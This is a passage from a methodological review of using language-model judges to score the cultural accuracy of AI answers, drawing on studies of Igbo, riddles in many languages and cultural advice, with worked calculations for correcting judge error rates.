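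Looking up facts did much worse. In another test, a model extracted the cultural claims from each sentence and checked them against Wikipedia or Google results, which gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. The comparison is harsh because the list of errors includes language mistakes that no encyclopedia would reveal. Still, 2,122 sentences contained both a claim that the search supported and an error that people had confirmed.

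In one case, a response about Korean funerals described *han* as a collective feeling of grief and sorrow. Search results supported that definition, but the response presented *han* as grief for the dead, whereas Koreans use the word for a much broader historical sorrow. The judge would need a source on how people use the word as well as its definition.

### Judging a whole answer

Judges can do better when choosing between a few verdicts than when searching a long text. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI system in a short written scene showed behaviour such as implicit stereotyping or encouraging a user's delusion. The options were "yes", "partially" and "no", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written a reason for each. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the majority in each country, with a weighted kappa of 0.63, which counts "yes" against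 "partially" as a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no".

The prewritten reasons probably helped the judge by showing it what to consider, and they may also have influenced the people. Even so, only one of the 11 questions underlying the scenes got the same majority answer in all 12 countries. People in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than others about scenes that invoked a stereotype. A judge that applies one standard everywhere will therefore be too lenient for some countries or too strict for others.

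All four judges agreed most with the human majority in countries where the raters agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Each country had only five raters, so a majority could be three against two. When raters are that divided, a judge's low score is a poor measure of how well it understands the country.

Ayad and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash score 13 models from 1 to 10 for each behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when the test named no country and 1.2 when it was set in Egypt. The cultural setting changed both the test conversation and the evaluation, so the scores may differ because Claude behaved differently, the Egyptian conversations were less provocative, or the judge applied a different standard. Having people and several judges score the same transcripts would help separate these explanations.

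### Fluency and cultural accuracy in Igbo

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* directly compares a judge's scores for language with its scores for cultural accuracy. One Igbo linguist scored all the answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 of the same ones from 0 to 2:

| Dimension | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 | 0.11 |
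| Richness | 0.054 | 0.510 | 0.10 |
| Language quality | 1.494 | 1.580 | 0.83 |
| Practical appropriateness | 0.767 | 1.560 | 0.26 |

Gemini was also one of the eight models the study tested, and the linguist gave it the highest scores. The researchers left Gemini's answers out of the comparison so that it could not favour them.

The kappa of 0.11 is low partly because the linguist rarely gave any credit. An average score of 0.054 means that at least 94% of the answers scored 0 for cultural accuracy, and such a lopsided mix of labels lowers kappa. Kappa therefore doesn't measure the size of the disagreement well, but the disagreement is real. Gemini matched the linguist's score only 60% of the time, and their scores differed by two points on one answer in eight.

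Because only one person rated the answers, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors. Another Igbo speaker might have given partial credit more often, and annotators were instructed to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. The study recommends having two people score 100 to 200 answers to measure how much Igbo speakers agree.

The high agreement on language is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some small models failed badly when they had to write in Igbo. One answer was almost entirely a single repeated word, and LLaMA 3 8B Lite scored zero on every dimension for all 59 questions asked in Igbo with English instructions. A judge can reach a high kappa by separating fluent text from failures like these, even if it misses the finer points of register that matter in an apology.

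The scores for practical appropriateness also seem to depend mostly on fluency. For every model, the linguist's average score for appropriateness was about half the average for language, while Gemini's two averages were nearly equal. This would explain why the linguist and Gemini ranked answers for appropriateness very similarly (correlation of 0.88) despite the low kappa. If the linguist gave most of the fluent answers a 1 and Gemini gave them a 2, subtracting a constant from Gemini's scores would improve the agreement, but neither set would be a good measure of whether an answer suits the situation.

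Model judges sometimes give lower scores than people do. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored 100 samples of tutoring answers in ten African languages, and the native speakers gave higher scores on most dimensions, including linguistic accuracy. Researchers therefore can't correct for a judge's generosity by lowering its scores on every task, because on some tasks that could increase the error.

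### Giving the judge the answer

Reference-guided judging means giving the judge the correct answer, the norm or a checklist. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 6,191 riddles with short answers, which volunteers from 62 communities wrote in their own languages. One German riddle asks for the name of the "German 9/11". Germans put the day before the month, so this means 9 November, and the answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for that date.

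Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the riddle, the reference answer and the tested model's reply. Two native speakers also scored 4,018 of the replies. On whether a reply was correct, the judges' kappa with each speaker was between 0.79 and 0.81, and the speakers' kappa with each other was 0.80.

The judges in Arif and colleagues' study of advice also had the documented norm as a reference. Their agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.72 and 0.73.

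These values are far above the 0.11 for cultural accuracy in Igbo, but the use of a reference answer is only one of several differences between the studies. Most riddle answers are one to four words long, while the Igbo answers were explanations of two to four sentences. The riddle judges were also newer models, and they scored a more even mix of right and wrong answers, which tends to raise kappa. The Igbo study does not publish the instructions given to its judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that model may have had the correct answer too.

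Other studies suggest that a reference is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasonable agreement. The judges in CuBEs reached an agreement of 0.63 without an answer key. CCBench's judge had a checklist for every reply, but it agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, by the estimate given earlier. GPT-5 also had a reference when it scored explanations for CURE, and its scores correlated well with people's.

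A reference probably helps a judge most when it leaves little to interpret. A judge given the answer *Schicksalstag* can easily reject "Reichstag fire". An instruction to present a medicine's benefits in terms of the patient's own health also supplies missing knowledge, but the judge still has to decide whether a vague sentence about feeling better is enough.

None of these studies had the same judge score the same answers with and without the reference. The Igbo benchmark would suit this experiment, because each question already has a correct answer that native speakers checked. If the reference explains most of the difference, giving it to a judge should sharply raise the judge's agreement with the linguist on cultural accuracy and hardly change their agreement on language.

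### References that are too narrow or wrong

A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. Someone who answers the German riddle with *Schicksalstag der Deutschen*, "the Germans' day of fate", is right, even though the reference answer is a single word. The two judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives, but only about 5% of those they had marked correct. Given how common each kind was, a judge with these error rates would wrongly reject roughly 14% of the correct answers that don't match the reference word for word.

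This is still much better than accepting only exact matches, which missed 47% of the correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues also reuse native speakers' decisions, so if a new model gives an answer that someone has already scored, that answer gets the same score. For the strongest models, those decisions and a few simple rules cover about 80% of replies, because strong models often give the same answers. The figure is only 2% to 13% for the smallest models, whose wrong answers are more varied.

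Extending the reference this way is harder for open answers. Two good apologies may share no sentence, so a list of approved drafts would help little. A list of what the apology must achieve would cover more drafts but leave the judge more to interpret.

Giving a model a false reference could be worse than giving it none. Arif and colleagues tested prompts that named a country but stated the opposite of its documented norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of advice that agreed with the real norm fell from 58% to 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 63% to 16% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 75% to 43% for Qwen 3.5 27B.

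The models still had the relevant knowledge. Blocking Llama's reply from drawing on the false statement inside the network raised the share from 18.0% to 58.0%, nearly the same as when the prompt stated no norm (58.8%). Training on examples with false norms also raised the share, to between 85% and 93% across the three models.

These models were giving advice, not judging it, and the study's judges were newer. But a judge that treats its reference the same way would fail correct answers whenever the reference is wrong, even ones it could have judged correctly without the reference, so the reference's source matters a lot. Arif and colleagues had a language model extract norms from the Cultural Atlas, and people checked whether the scenarios reflected those norms but not whether the norms were true. In CulturalRiddles, a native speaker wrote each riddle and its answer, and at least one other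 native speaker verified both.

Most communities in CulturalRiddles had only one or two native speakers as writers, who could know a great deal about their own region and little about another. For a question about manners, it would be safer to have several people write reference answers independently and to keep the differences between them, so that the judge can accept more than one answer.

### When two judges disagree

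Nguyen and colleagues accept a score for a reply only if both judges give it. When the judges disagreed about whether a reply was correct, the two native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as on the other replies. The judges' disagreements can therefore help identify difficult cases for native speakers to review. Only about 100 to 115 replies per leading model would need this review, out of more than 6,000.

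Agreement between the two judges is less informative because they share about two-thirds of their errors. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. Strong models may give wrong answers that are unusually plausible. These models get only about a fifth to a quarter of the riddles wrong, so this leniency would add at most about two percentage points to a score based entirely on the judges.

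Disagreement also misses many disputed answers, as a rough calculation shows. The judges failed to agree on a score for at most 8% of the replies they handled. Native speakers gave different scores to 39% of the replies on which the judges disagreed, and to about 7.6% of the rest. If these rates apply to all the replies:

disputed, judges disagree = 0.08 × 0.39 = 0.031

disputed, judges agree = 0.92 × 0.076 = 0.070

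The judges therefore agree on about 70% of the replies that people would dispute, so native speakers also need to review a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree. In Arif and colleagues' study, the judges agreed with each other on 94% of responses but with people on only about 86%, so their agreement with each other would have overstated their accuracy.

A second judge with a different reference, written by someone from another region or generation, might reveal more than swapping one of the judges for a model from another company. A swap might reduce shared errors, but Gemini and DeepSeek already come from different companies.

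### Correcting a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its overall results without checking every answer. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The pass rate the judge reports is:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

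Rearranging gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Arif and colleagues' published figures imply these counts for one of their judges, Gemma 4 31B, where "aligned" means that the advice agrees with the documented norm:

| | Judge: aligned | Judge: not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| People: aligned | 49 | 13 |
| People: not aligned | 2 | 41 |

Sensitivity is 49/62, or 0.79, and specificity is 41/43, or 0.953. This judge rarely passes bad advice but rejects about a fifth of the good advice. When the prompt named the country, the study's judges labelled 58.2% of Llama's advice as aligned. The corrected rate is:

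(0.582 + 0.953 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.953 − 1) = 0.535 / 0.743 = 0.72

When the country is not named, the reported rate of 43.7% becomes 52.5%, and the benefit of naming it grows from 14.5 to 19.5 percentage points. Random mistakes by a judge tend to make differences between conditions look smaller than they are.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human sample. With 62 aligned annotations, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87, which would put Llama's corrected rate between 86% and 65%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 105 annotations cover only 65 different responses. The formula also becomes useless when a judge is barely better than guessing, since sensitivity and specificity then add up to about 1 and the denominator is close to zero.

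The error rates may also differ between conditions. When the prompt gave Llama both the country and the correct norm, the judges labelled 92.6% of its advice as aligned. The formula corrects this to an impossible 118%, because judges with a sensitivity of 0.79 would label only 79% of the advice as aligned even if all of it were. Their sensitivity must have been higher in this condition, perhaps because Llama repeated the norm from the prompt and left them less to interpret.

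Researchers should therefore have people check some answers from every condition and language they want to compare, and publish the four counts for each. In CulturalRiddles, the judges' agreement with native speakers ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Catalan and Belarusian. A single correction for all languages would probably be too small for Swahili and too large for Catalan.
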